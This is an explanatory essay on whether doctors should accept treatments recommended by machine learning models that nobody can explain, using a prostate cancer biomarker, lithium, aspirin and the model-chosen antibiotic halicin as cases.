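# Medical treatments found by machine learning that no human can explain, and when to accept them

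## What it means for a treatment to have no human explanation

Machine learning programs find patterns in data instead of following rules that people wrote down. Researchers and doctors now use them to pick out candidate drugs, set doses and decide which patients should have a treatment. Some of the resulting advice comes with reasons that a doctor can check. In other cases the advice may well be right, but nobody, including the people who built the program, can explain how the program produced it. Medicine has long used unexplained treatments. Lithium, for example, became a standard drug for bipolar disorder before anyone knew how it works. But with machine learning, people may not know why a treatment was recommended, in addition to not knowing how it works.

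A hypothetical 74-year-old man has intermediate-risk prostate cancer that has not spread. He is going to have radiotherapy, and his doctor suggests adding four to six months of hormone therapy, drugs that deprive the tumour of testosterone. *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer* (Spratt, Tang and colleagues, 2023) lists the side effects as hot flashes, declining libido and erectile function, loss of muscle, osteoporosis and possible harm to the heart and brain. Before deciding, he and his doctor order a commercial test from Artera. A technician scans a stained slice of his biopsy, and software combines the image with his age, a blood marker and a few other clinical facts. The result is negative. In a past trial, the drugs gave no clear protection to men with this result, so he decides to go without them.

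Nobody can tell the patient what in his biopsy led to his result. The sample report that Artera (2023) published contains a positive or negative label, some risk estimates and figures from the trial, but no explanation of what in the image produced the label. In an interview, *The Use of AI to Identify Predictive, Pathology-Based Biomarkers* (2022), Daniel Spratt, the oncologist who led the research, said he suspected that the software picks up a combination of dozens of features on the slide, many of which humans cannot interpret.

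*Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first 200 men in an Australian trial of the test. Before testing, 74 of them had decided with their doctors to have hormone therapy. After receiving results based on a pattern no pathologist can name, 52 of the 74 dropped that plan. The trial had no comparison group and Artera was a partner in it, so enthusiasm for the test may account for some of the shift.

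### Three things that can be missing

The man's doctor knows how hormone therapy works. Testosterone drives the growth of most prostate cancers, and the drugs cut off the supply or block the signal. That is a mechanism of action, the chain of events in the body by which a treatment has its effect. But the doctor doesn't know how the model got from the slide to the word "negative". A model is opaque if no person can follow how it gets from input to output, even with full access to it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) distinguishes an understanding of how a model works from an explanation of how the world works, and complains that people use the same word for both. With lithium, doctors didn't know how the drug acted in the body, but no model was involved, and the evidence that it helps was a comparison of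 patients that anyone could follow.

A person can also have every step laid open and still have no explanation they can grasp. Polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many DNA variants into one number for inherited risk, are a good example. The score for heart disease that Patel and Khera (2022), in *Advances and Applications of Polygenic Scores for Coronary Artery Disease*, discuss uses 6.6 million variants; *Highly elevated polygenic risk scores are better predictors of myocardial infarction risk* puts the exact count at 6,630,150. The calculation is a weighted sum:

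score = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Here d is the number of copies of a variant that the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and w is the weight that earlier genetic studies gave it. Someone with a calculator could check the score in about eleven weeks, working without stopping at one term a second. But no explanation of why a person's score is high is short enough to hold in mind. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two.

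The score may also matter for treatment. Patel and Khera report that in pooled trials of statins, the drugs cut the relative risk of heart disease by 46% in the group with the highest genetic risk and by 26% in everyone else. These analyses were done after the trials had finished, so they are only suggestive. But a doctor who used the score to choose patients would be giving a drug whose main action, lowering cholesterol, is familiar, and the method of choosing would be entirely open to inspection, yet the reason for the choice would be too long to tell the patient.

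These gaps are partly linked. If nobody can follow how a model reached its choice, nobody can give a short, faithful account of that process either. But there may still be a short account of how the treatment works. Suppose a model picks one molecule from a library of thousands, and biologists later find that the molecule blocks a single bacterial enzyme. They can then explain in one sentence how the drug works, but they still can't explain why the model chose it.

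### Why access to the model does not help

Artera's test uses neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function built from simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function that works roughly like a threshold. The weights start out more or less random, so the output is useless at first. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes how training improves it. Researchers feed in examples with known answers, and a formula called the loss, often the squared difference, measures how far off each output is. If a patient's cancer did spread (coded as 1) and the network's output was 0.3, the loss is 0.7 squared, or 0.49. The training program works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes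 and repeats the process. An output of 0.4 would bring the loss down to 0.36. At the end, the researchers test the network on examples kept out of training, because a network can fit its training data very well and still fail on other patients.

For the prostate test, Spratt and colleagues cut scanned slides into small squares and ran more than 2.5 million of them through an image network 200 times. The network picked out recurring features of tissue without any information on how patients fared. A second stage then linked those features, together with clinical data, to whether a patient's cancer later spread. UroToday's *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes a version in which the image network reduces a patient's slides to 128 numbers, and calls the model "non–human-interpretable". No one wrote a rule such as "crowded glands mean the drug will help", and the finished file contains no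 such rule.

So the developers can print out every weight and still have no explanation. Watching the training doesn't help much either. Stein and Raidl argue that small differences in the starting weights or the training data can make training turn out quite differently, and that some of the resulting opacity may be irreducible, since removing its sources would change how these systems learn.

The neural network differs from the polygenic score more in how its parts combine than in size, since the score also has millions of weights. Changing one variant moves the polygenic score by a fixed amount, whatever the rest of the genome looks like, so a geneticist can study the terms one by one. In a neural network, the effect of one patch of tissue depends on what is in the others, so the patches can't be studied separately. Complexity is a property of the model alone, whereas opacity also depends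 on the person trying to understand it. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, trace the philosophical use of "opacity" to Paul Humphreys, who applied it to computer simulations most of whose steps people cannot directly inspect and verify. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) adds that one should always ask to whom a system is opaque, since it may be opaque to the user but not the programmer, or to both until an expert analyst examines it. It reserves "deep opacity" for systems that would remain opaque to any expert.

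To a doctor treating a patient, a model kept as a trade secret feels much the same as one nobody can explain, but the cause is completely different. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes that first version as a proprietary logistic regression, which is a weighted sum turned into a probability and one of the simplest kinds of prediction model. Doctors couldn't see the formula because Epic owned it, and Epic could have changed that by publishing it. Publishing the weights of Artera's network would let outsiders test it more freely, but they still couldn't explain how it reaches its predictions.

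### What counts as an explanation in medicine

Philosophers of medicine disagree about what makes an explanation good. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, a review by Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), relies mainly on three ideas. A causal explanation identifies what would change the outcome if someone intervened on it. A mechanistic explanation traces the steps in the body through which the change happens. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it suits the listener's purpose: a physician needs enough causal and statistical detail to justify intervening, a patient needs a plausible story in everyday language, and a regulator needs something to audit. Pragmatists hold that no explanation is ideal in every context (*How can we trust opaque systems?*, 2025).

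Whether the man with prostate cancer has an explanation depends on the standard. A good trial can support a causal claim, that adding the drugs changes little for men with his label. The mechanistic explanation is incomplete because nobody can trace the steps from the look of his tissue to a weak response. By the pragmatic standard, hearing that "men with your result did about as well without the drugs" may be enough for him, but it would not satisfy a pathologist.

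### Proposing, testing and applying a treatment

How much a missing explanation matters depends on what people are doing with the treatment. When they are only proposing one, an explanation mostly saves effort. A chemist who knows why a molecule ought to work can try similar molecules and guess at side effects. A candidate proposed without that knowledge may be just as good, and laboratory experiments will weed out many of the bad ones. Even Rudin, a firm critic of opaque models, accepts that they can be useful in discovery.

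Testing is meant to establish whether a treatment works, and the main obstacle is confounding, a false or distorted link between treatment and outcome produced by something that affects both. If a researcher used hospital records to compare men who had hormone therapy with men who did not, the treated men would have been sicker to begin with, because doctors give the drugs more readily to men with worse tumours. The drugs could then look harmful even if they helped. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups differ systematically only in that.

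Spratt and colleagues tested their model on a randomised trial that had assigned men to radiotherapy alone or to radiotherapy plus four months of hormone drugs. They finalised the model before applying it to slides from 1,594 of the men. The slides dated from before treatment, so the model's label for a man could not depend on which treatment he got. The men with each label therefore formed a smaller randomised trial.

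The results are given as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio is the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in another, so a value below 1 means fewer events in the first group. Among the 543 men with a positive label, the ratio for distant spread of the cancer was 0.34, meaning that men on the drugs developed distant tumours at roughly a third of the rate of men without them. (The exact measure was a variant that allows for men who die of something else first.) The ratio doesn't show how common the event was, which is usually more useful for a patient to know. After 15 years, the cancer had spread in an estimated 14.4% of positive-label men who had radiotherapy alone and 4.0% of those who also had the drugs, so treating about ten such men prevents spread in one of them.

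Among the 1,051 men with a negative label, the figures were 7.4% and 6.9%, with a hazard ratio of 0.92. The 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 0.59 to 1.43. That range includes both a worthwhile benefit and some harm, so a negative label means only that no benefit was shown.

None of this arithmetic uses a mechanism. Mattioli and Pelillo set out both sides of the debate over whether a treatment that has passed such a test still needs one. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson hold that a causal claim in medicine needs evidence of both statistical dependence and a mechanism, because a correlation may not be causal. Alex John London argues that medicine often does well on associations that researchers have confirmed without robust causal models, and that accuracy should come before explanation. Doboszewski and Elder take a similar view of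 astronomy, where they would trust opaque methods so long as other methods provide an independent check. Where the evidence is a randomised trial, London's position seems stronger, since random assignment already addresses most of Russo and Williamson's concern.

Knowing the mechanism helps in judging whether a result applies to patients unlike those in the trial. Wegener and colleagues point out that the data behind the prostate test came mainly from men given conventional doses of radiotherapy, and that today's higher doses may reduce the drugs' added benefit. Someone who knew the biological meaning of the pattern in the slide could reason about whether it still matters at the higher dose. Without that knowledge, only new data can settle the question.

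Applying the treatment to one patient brings in facts that were never in the data. Rudin argues that black boxes handle such facts badly, because nobody can tell how much they should change the answer. That seems true of some facts but not others. *A multicentre implementation trial of an Artificial Intelligence-driven biomarker* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2025), the trial's protocol, lists the model's inputs as the biopsy image, age, the blood marker, and the grade and stage of the tumour. If a patient has a weak heart, his doctor can see that the model took no account of it and can weigh the danger separately. But suppose that years of inflammation have changed the look of his prostate tissue. The doctor could check whether a readable model counts inflamed tissue towards the score, but has to guess whether the label from Artera's model still applies to this patient.

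## Lithium and other medicines used before anyone knew how they work

Doctors prescribe lithium salts for bipolar disorder, in which periods of mania (extreme excitement and restlessness) alternate with periods of depression. Nobody knows how lithium steadies mood. Philosophers who write about opaque models often cite it, because if doctors may prescribe a drug they can't explain, perhaps they may also act on a computer's recommendation they can't explain. Whether the comparison works depends on what people knew about lithium and how they learned it.

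### How lithium came into psychiatry

Nineteenth-century doctors gave lithium because of a mistaken theory about uric acid. Lithium salts dissolve uric acid, which forms crystals in the joints of people with gout, and many prominent physicians blamed it for illnesses from asthma to mania. Fountoulakis (2025), in *The Rise of a Legend*, recounts how the Danish psychiatrist Carl Lange gave lithium for recurrent depression in the 1880s, after seeing a sediment in his patients' urine that he mistook for uric acid. His doses were close to today's, and he reported good results. But dissolving uric acid in the body would take a poisonous amount of lithium, and psychiatrists stopped using the drug when they abandoned the theory.

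John Cade, an Australian psychiatrist, rediscovered lithium in the late 1940s, again through mistaken reasoning. He believed that people with mania had too much of some normal bodily substance and that it would turn up in their urine. He injected urine into guinea pigs and concluded, wrongly, that urine from manic patients was especially deadly. The poison seemed to be urea, and he wanted to test it in combination with uric acid. Uric acid barely dissolves in water, so he used its most soluble salt, lithium urate. The salt protected the animals and made them lethargic, and other lithium salts protected them too. Fountoulakis suspects that the lethargy was an early sign of lithium poisoning, since later researchers could reproduce it only with toxic doses.

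Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, calls Cade's discovery "a comedy of errors". Cade took lithium himself for two weeks and then gave it to ten patients with mania. All ten improved, and five went home. He also tried it on six people with schizophrenia and three with depression, according to the historian Schioldann. Cade's first patient, WB, died of lithium poisoning in May 1950, and Cade gave up the drug. In America, several people had died after using lithium chloride in place of table salt, and regulators banned the product, according to *Lithium orotate*.

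Lithium became usable because doctors could measure it in patients' blood. In Melbourne, Edward Trautner and Charles Noack tracked these levels with a new instrument, and lowered or stopped the dose when signs of poisoning appeared. None of their 100 patients died, and all but one of the thirty or so with mania improved. They learned how much lithium was too much by watching patients, without knowing what it did in the brain.

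In Denmark, Mogens Schou ran the first controlled trial of lithium in mania, published in 1954, in which a coin flip decided whether some of the patients got lithium or a placebo. Later he and Poul Baastrup reported that lithium also prevented new episodes. Their patients had relapsed every eight months on average before treatment, and every 60 to 85 months on it. But they were comparing the same people before and after starting lithium, and people tend to start a treatment when they are at their worst, so some would have improved anyway. Psychiatrists at the Maudsley Hospital in London called the preventive effect a myth. Fountoulakis thinks that lithium does prevent episodes, but that the psychiatrists' criticism of the methods was probably right.

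Schou's group had been reluctant to withdraw lithium from patients who were doing well on it. In 1970 they published a trial that replaced the drug with a placebo in some of these patients, without telling them or their doctors who was on which. Patients who stayed on lithium relapsed less often. The psychiatrists Grof and Angst, who worked with Schou, have since thanked Barry Blackwell, one of the fiercest critics, for forcing that trial. American regulators approved lithium for mania in 1970 and for prevention in 1974.

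### What the trials show

Researchers have run 21 randomised trials of lithium as a long-term treatment, far more than for any other bipolar drug, according to *Why is lithium [not] the drug of choice for bipolar disorder?*. An older review, *Current status of lithium therapy in affective disorders*, covered eight double-blind trials comparing lithium with placebo, and every one found fewer relapses on lithium.

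It is less clear that lithium beats other drugs. In the BALANCE trial, 59% of patients on lithium had new episodes, against 69% on valproate, an epilepsy drug that also steadies mood. Doctors would therefore have to treat about ten patients with lithium instead of valproate for one more to stay well. Belmaker considers lithium one of several reasonable first choices. Bauer (2026) disagrees, writing in *Lithium first choice* that it "unquestionably produces the most dramatic benefits" of any psychiatric drug.

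Lithium may also prevent suicide. *Prevention of suicidal behavior with lithium treatment* pools 13 randomised trials, in which 14 of 1,498 patients on lithium attempted or died by suicide, compared with 36 of 2,338 on placebo or other drugs. In the combined analysis, the odds were about half as high for patients on lithium. But the researchers in those trials had not set out to study suicide and recorded these events only as side effects. *History of Suicide Prevention with Lithium Treatment* describes a rare placebo-controlled trial designed to study it. All three suicides were in the placebo group, but the difference in suicidal acts was not statistically significant.

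### What is known about how lithium works

Lithium has many known effects on the brain, but it is hard to tell which of them, if any, steadies mood. Belmaker describes how each generation of researchers found that lithium altered whatever they were studying at the time, from dopamine receptors to gene activity.

For two decades, the leading theory was that lithium works by reducing the supply of inositol, a substance nerve cells use to relay signals. At the concentrations doctors use, lithium blocks an enzyme that helps maintain that supply. The busiest cells would run short first, which would explain why lithium calms overactive ones. If the theory is right, another drug that blocks the same enzyme should act like lithium. Belmaker's laboratory tested one such drug, ebselen, which lowers inositol in the brain, and reported in 2020 that it failed to reproduce lithium's effects in important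 animal tests.

A second candidate is GSK-3, an enzyme involved in metabolism, gene activity and cell death. *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* counts it among lithium's best described targets. But directly inhibiting GSK-3 in the laboratory takes about 2.1 millimoles of lithium per litre, roughly three times the 0.6 to 0.8 that Bauer gives as the ideal level in blood. Belmaker therefore asks whether inhibiting GSK-3 explains lithium's benefits or its toxicity. *Lithium in Bipolar Disorder* favours the idea that several effects inside the cell work together. That may be true, but it is hard to test because no single failed experiment would count against it.

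Patients are worse off because no one knows how lithium works. No laboratory test can predict who will respond to lithium, so doctors find out by trying it. Long-term use can damage the kidneys, and chemists who would like to make a safer version don't know which of lithium's effects to keep.

### Aspirin and modafinil

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew the main way it works, and for almost a hundred before anyone knew the details. A chemist at the German company Bayer made the drug in 1897, and it went on sale in 1899. In 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that promote pain, fever and inflammation. By the 1990s researchers could see in atomic detail how the drug blocks the enzyme responsible. *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022) dates the explanation to 1995, which is too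 late because Vane had already found the main mechanism in 1971.

Modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, is a more recent case. Zittrain quotes the leaflet packed with Provigil, a brand of modafinil, as saying that the drug's mechanism is unknown. Drug companies have long found medicines by trying substances on animals and taking the promising ones into human trials. Regulators can approve a drug based on the human trials without knowing why it works.

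### London's argument

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London cited aspirin and lithium to argue that doctors should not reject a model just because it is opaque. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus. They called London the figurehead of the side that puts accuracy first.

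London argues that people expect experts to explain their decisions because experts in fields such as engineering can. An engineer can say why a bridge needs a certain beam, because engineers know almost all the causes that matter and can calculate the loads. Medical knowledge has many more gaps, so a doctor who can't explain a treatment isn't necessarily a bad doctor. Doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium without knowing how they worked, and they often can't spell out how they adjust treatments for a patient's age or other illnesses. London cites Aristotle's example of a healer who knows from experience that chicken is good for the sick but can't say why. Such a person may do better than someone who knows only the theory.

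Medical theories are often wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although most had some rationale behind them. Some plausible theories have also done great harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes far more than the tumour, because they believed that taking out as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that this theory was false. Other doctors gave women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow, because of a mistaken theory about how the drugs acted. Researchers also had to stop a trial of beta-carotene and retinol, a form of vitamin A, in people at high risk of lung cancer, because those taking the supplements had more lung cancer and more deaths than the control group.

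London concludes that careful testing justifies a treatment, with or without a theory of how it works, and that opaque models should meet the same standard. This is close to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand means accepting avoidable deaths. London wants developers to test a model on data from varied settings, then in trials that compare it with ordinary care on outcomes that matter to patients. Hospitals should use it only for the task it was tested on and keep checking it afterwards.

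The breast cancer cases show that a plausible explanation can't replace a trial. But an explanation may still be useful after the trial. Lithium suggests this, since knowing its mechanism might help doctors choose patients and chemists improve the drug. The argument also doesn't justify using models that have only done well in a laboratory. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) describes a Google system for finding diabetic eye disease that was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit pictures. In real clinics, where many pictures were blurred or badly lit, it often couldn't read them and became a burden to the nurses. London's conditions would have required a test in such clinics first.

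### Chan's reply

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, grants that an opaque model may be reliable but objects to it anyway. Chan argues that doctors have a moral duty, whatever the law says, to be able to explain a diagnosis or recommendation, because they need this ability to treat patients effectively and with respect for their dignity and autonomy.

The case for explanation is partly practical. Some patients refuse to believe bad news because they don't understand where it came from, and an explanation can persuade them to accept treatment. Others stop treatment because of side effects. Chan cites evidence that patients whose doctors answer all their questions are more likely to continue. A doctor who wants to relieve a side effect without making the treatment less effective may also need to know roughly how the treatment works. The rest of the case is about consent.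 A patient who cares more about a clear head than a few extra months of life can't easily weigh a recommendation if nobody can say why it was chosen over the alternatives.

Chan allows two exceptions. A doctor may use an opaque model as a "co-pilot", much as a writer uses a spellchecker, if the doctor can confirm the suggestion independently. A desperate patient may also consent to an unexplained recommendation, because they have little to lose.

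The obvious objection is that doctors prescribe lithium without knowing how it works. Chan calls the comparison "inapt" because the doctor does know why this patient is getting it. The patient has had episodes of mania, people of a similar age and history took part in the trials, and a certain share of them did well. An opaque model might give the doctor a probability of success, but the doctor wouldn't know which facts about the patient had affected it. Chan agrees that the doctor could look up the trials of whatever drug the model recommends, and classes this as co-pilot use. The disputed cases are those where the model recommends a drug that no trial has tested for the patient's illness.

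Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can compare a patient with the people in a model's training data, just as they can with the people in a drug trial. This would reveal a model trained on the wrong population, but it doesn't fully address Chan's point, since the doctor still wouldn't know whether age, for example, affected the result. Their better reply concerns idiopathic illnesses, which have no known cause. Doctors treat such illnesses all the time, and nobody seems to think that the patients can't give informed consent.

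Chan is right that a doctor can tell a patient more about lithium than about a model's recommendation. But if a randomised trial had shown that patients lived longer when their doctors followed a certain model, the doctor could tell a patient that and describe the risks of the recommended drug. Many patients, though not all, would find that enough, and calling it a failure of care seems too strong. An explanation matters more when patients compete for something scarce. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, use the example of donated livers to argue that fairness requires an allocation system whose workings people can explain. A patient passed over for a transplant has a claim to know why someone else came first, and a good overall survival rate doesn't explain that.

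### Is an unexplained recommendation like an unexplained drug?

Lithium carbonate is the same substance in every pharmacy, so when a trial shows that it prevents relapses, later patients get the same drug that the trial patients got. A model may also stay the same if its developers stop changing it, but each patient receives its output, which depends on that patient's data.

This matters little if a model has only a few possible outputs. The prostate test has two, so each applied to hundreds of men, enough to test the hormone drugs within each group. But a model that chooses among three drugs, four doses and five schedules has 60 possible recommendations. If 1,200 patients in a trial follow the model, each recommendation goes to 20 on average, too few to show whether it does harm. The trial could still show that these patients did better as a group than patients who had ordinary care. A new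 patient would then be relying on the model's average results, with very little evidence about the particular combination it picked.

Drugs have a milder form of the same problem, because an average doesn't show which people a drug fails to help. Lithium's effect varies between patients even though the drug is the same, and doctors can't predict who will be among the 41% who stay well.

Results from drug trials may also be more likely to hold in new settings. Blackman and Veerapen quote the argument that a model can do much worse in another hospital in the same city, because the patients or the equipment differ. Poor lighting disrupted Google's eye system, for example, but would not affect how a lithium tablet works. Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures come from inadequate training data, which open development would reveal, and that a model can give a plausible explanation and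 still be wrong. That seems fair, but it means that a model may need testing again in each new setting, which is rarely necessary for a pill.

Lithium poisoning made WB vomit, and later doctors could catch the danger with a blood test, but a bad recommendation from an opaque model looks just like a good one. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, warns that black boxes "fail silently". Drugs sometimes fail silently too. No doctor could have told from a single case of lung cancer that beta-carotene had contributed to it, and it took a trial with a control group to reveal the harm. Hospitals that use opaque models would similarly need to keep comparing what the models predicted with what happened to the patients.

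### Intellectual debt

Zittrain, a scholar of law and technology, uses the term "intellectual debt" for what builds up when people use answers before they know why the answers are right. Such answers can be well worth using, and Zittrain thinks that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. Researchers sometimes find the explanation later, as they did with aspirin, and that explanation gave them ideas for better painkillers. They still haven't explained how lithium works after more than 75 years of use.

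One danger is that nobody can tell how well an unexplained answer will work in unusual conditions. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no change, and Google's image software identified it as guacamole with complete confidence. Zittrain notes that similar tricks work on programs that classify skin growths as harmless or cancerous, and that someone might use them to get insurers to pay for treatment.

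Another danger lies in combinations. Two drugs that are safe separately may be harmful together, and if nobody knows how either one works, nobody can foresee it. The number of pairs among n drugs is

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

because each drug can pair with every other one, and this count includes each pair twice. With 20 unexplained drugs there are 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs to test. With 100 there are 4,950, so five times as many drugs means about 26 times as many tests. Zittrain writes that the number of tests must grow exponentially, which is too strong for pairs but correct for combinations of every size. Twenty drugs can be combined in more than a million ways. Nobody runs all these tests, and in practice many interactions come to light only after the drugs are on sale.

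Doctors can predict some of a drug's interactions even when they only partly understand how it works. They don't know how lithium steadies mood, but they know that it leaves the body through the kidneys. They can therefore predict that some diuretics, drugs that change how the kidneys handle salt and water, will raise its level in the blood. But interactions that depend on whatever lithium does in the brain remain unpredictable.

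Zittrain's larger worry is that machine learning will spread this problem far beyond drugs, as models take in data that other models have produced. Even very simple programs can interact in ways their owners don't expect. In 2011 a biologist, Michael Eisen, found two booksellers on Amazon each asking more than $1.7 million for an ordinary book about flies. One seller always set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Each full round of adjustments therefore raised both prices by about 27%, enough to take a $50 book past $1.7 million in 44 rounds. Eisen could work out what had happened because each rule was a single multiplication. If two opaque models in a hospital, say one that chose drugs and one that set doses, made each other's errors worse, the staff might see the bad results without ever finding the cause.

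Zittrain wants a public record of where people rely on unexplained answers, but does not propose that they stop. He also wants researchers to have access to widely used models and their data, so that they can look for explanations where the stakes are highest. Belmaker, who has spent decades looking for a theory of how lithium works, is less hopeful about finding one. He thinks patients might now gain more from research that compares the available drugs and predicts who will respond to each.

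## Halicin and silmitasertib, two drugs singled out by models

The doctors who first gave patients lithium had a theory about why it should work, though it was wrong. In 2020 researchers at MIT and elsewhere reported a possible antibiotic they had chosen without any theory of how it would kill bacteria. A neural network had scored thousands of molecules for how likely they were to stop bacteria growing, and one that scored highly was a little-known candidate drug for diabetes, which the researchers renamed halicin. In 2025 a team from Google and Yale used a far larger model to pick out an existing drug, silmitasertib, as a way to make some tumours more visible to the immune system.

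Nobody can follow how either model selected its drug, but the researchers could test both proposals in a laboratory before anyone had to rely on them.

### How a neural network picked halicin

Most classes of antibiotics come from chemicals that soil microbes make, and researchers who search the soil today keep finding the same chemicals. Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) add in *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery* that large-scale screening of synthetic molecules, which began in the 1980s, has not produced any new antibiotics for patients.

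To make the search cheaper, the researchers first grew *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, with each of 2,335 substances, mostly approved drugs plus some chemicals from plants, animals and microbes. They labelled a substance a hit if it cut growth by at least 80%, and 120 did, about one in twenty.

Then they trained a network to predict the label from a molecule's structure. The network works on a diagram like the ones chemists draw, with atoms joined by bonds. Each bond starts with a list of numbers describing the atoms at its ends. The program repeatedly recalculates each bond's numbers from those of the bonds next to it, so they reflect its immediate neighbours at first and later larger pieces of the molecule, such as a ring with a side chain. The program then combines all the lists into one for the whole molecule, and further layers turn that list into a probability that the molecule is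 a hit. Training determined which groups of atoms the network used, a choice chemists had made for older programs, although the researchers also fed in some standard chemical measurements because 2,335 examples are few for a neural network.

On molecules kept out of training, the network scored a hit higher than a non-hit about 90% of the time. The researchers next used it to score the Drug Repurposing Hub, a library of 6,111 molecules investigated as treatments for human diseases. They tested the 99 top scorers that were not in the training set, and 51 of them stopped *E. coli* from growing. Of the 63 lowest scorers, only 2 did. That 52% success rate among the top scorers is about ten times the rate in the first collection. The comparison is rough because the two collections contain different molecules, but it suggests that the network could let a laboratory skip most of its tests.

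Halicin ranked only 89th. To choose among the 51 molecules, the researchers looked for one that was still experimental, had little in common with the molecules in the training set, and that a second network rated as unlikely to be toxic. Halicin met all these conditions. People therefore made much of the choice themselves, for reasons that are easy to state.

They then tried halicin on mice with wounds infected with *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that often infects hospital patients. The strain resisted the usual antibiotics. After a day, mice treated with a plain cream had about 100 million bacteria per gram of tissue, while five of the six mice treated with halicin cream had too few to detect. They also infected other mice with *Clostridioides difficile*, which causes severe inflammation of the gut. All four mice that got halicin were free of the infection after four days, whereas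 metronidazole, a standard treatment, worked no better than a placebo. The groups were tiny, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

The network did badly on molecules unlike those it was trained on. In a library of 9,997 molecules collected for tuberculosis research, no score was above 0.37, and none of the 200 top scorers worked against *E. coli*. In that case, the low scores correctly suggested that the molecules would not work. After retraining the network with these failures included, the researchers spent four days scoring more than 107 million molecules from an online database, about a hundred times as many as a laboratory could test physically. They picked 23 that scored well and looked unlike any known antibiotic, and eight of these worked against at least one species of bacteria.

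### How halicin kills bacteria

The training data recorded only whether *E. coli* grew, not why, so the researchers had to do experiments to learn how halicin works. A common method is to expose bacteria to a drug until some become resistant, then see which genes have changed. The researchers tried this for 30 days, but no resistant bacteria appeared.

The researchers instead measured which genes *E. coli* turned up or down when exposed to halicin. Genes for swimming became less active, and at low doses genes for collecting iron became more active. Earlier research had linked the loss of swimming to a failure of the cell's power supply. Bacteria pump protons (hydrogen ions) out through their membrane, and the protons flowing back in drive much of the cell's machinery. The protons flow back in because the outside is more acidic than the inside and because there is a voltage across the membrane.

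Stokes and colleagues concluded from several tests that halicin destroys the difference in acidity, perhaps after binding to iron. Halicin became weaker when the researchers made the surroundings more alkaline. A dye that responds to the voltage showed the voltage rising, which is how bacteria compensate when the difference in acidity collapses. Halicin also made tetracycline, an antibiotic that depends on the difference in acidity to enter the cell, less effective, but it made kanamycin, which enters mainly because of the voltage, more effective.

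That doesn't explain why the network gave halicin a high score. Halicin and metronidazole both contain a nitro group (a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens), and the network may have relied on that, but this is only a guess. The score would hardly matter any more to a doctor treating an infection.

### What became of halicin

Within days of the announcement, the infectious disease physician John Rex guessed in AMR.Solutions' *Chemicals vs. drugs (Part 1)* (2020) that halicin was "not a drug". He pointed out that steam and bleach also kill bacteria, and that substances that kill nearly every kind of bacterium often poison people as well. Finding candidates faster with a model doesn't shorten the work he said was left, which included toxicology, manufacturing and working out how the body handles the drug.

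Later tests were fairly reassuring about poisoning, though Rex's worry was reasonable. *Safety and efficacy evaluation of halicin as an effective drug* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that a dose of about 2 grams per kilogram of body weight killed half the mice tested. Rats given a tenth of that dose every day for 90 days lost weight and had slight kidney inflammation. A bigger difficulty is that halicin is poorly absorbed from the gut and the body gets rid of it quickly, so a pill might do little for an infection in the blood or lungs. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest it for gut infections, which seems sensible because Stokes and colleagues had cleared *C. difficile* from mice by giving them halicin by mouth.

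Bacteria can become resistant to halicin after all. When Zhang and colleagues exposed *Staphylococcus aureus* to low doses for 90 days, three times as long as the first experiment on *E. coli*, the concentration needed to stop its growth rose from 8 to 64 micrograms per millilitre. Results also vary between laboratories. In the experiments by Stokes and colleagues, 2 micrograms per millilitre stopped *E. coli* from growing, whereas a Moroccan study, *Halicin* (2025), reported 16 for a different standard strain and 16 to 64 for resistant bacteria from patients.

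Chemists are still working on halicin, and *Thiazolyl-Methylthio-1,3,4-Thiadiazole Hybrids as Halicin Analogues with Antimicrobial and Antibiofilm Activities* (2026) describes new variants. But six years after halicin made the news, no antibiotic found with AI had reached human trials, according to Nature's *AI is taking on antibiotic resistance* (2026). Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at MIT who helped to lead the halicin work, said in the article that "we still don't really have a new antibiotic".

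### A model that predicted how an antibiotic works

Jonathan Stokes, who runs a laboratory at McMaster University in Canada, says in MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* that the major hurdle is now learning what molecules do inside bacteria, rather than finding ones that kill bacteria in a dish. He says nobody can develop them into safe treatments without knowing that. Aspirin shows that this is too strong as a general rule, but a developer who knows what a drug attacks can check whether human cells have anything similar.

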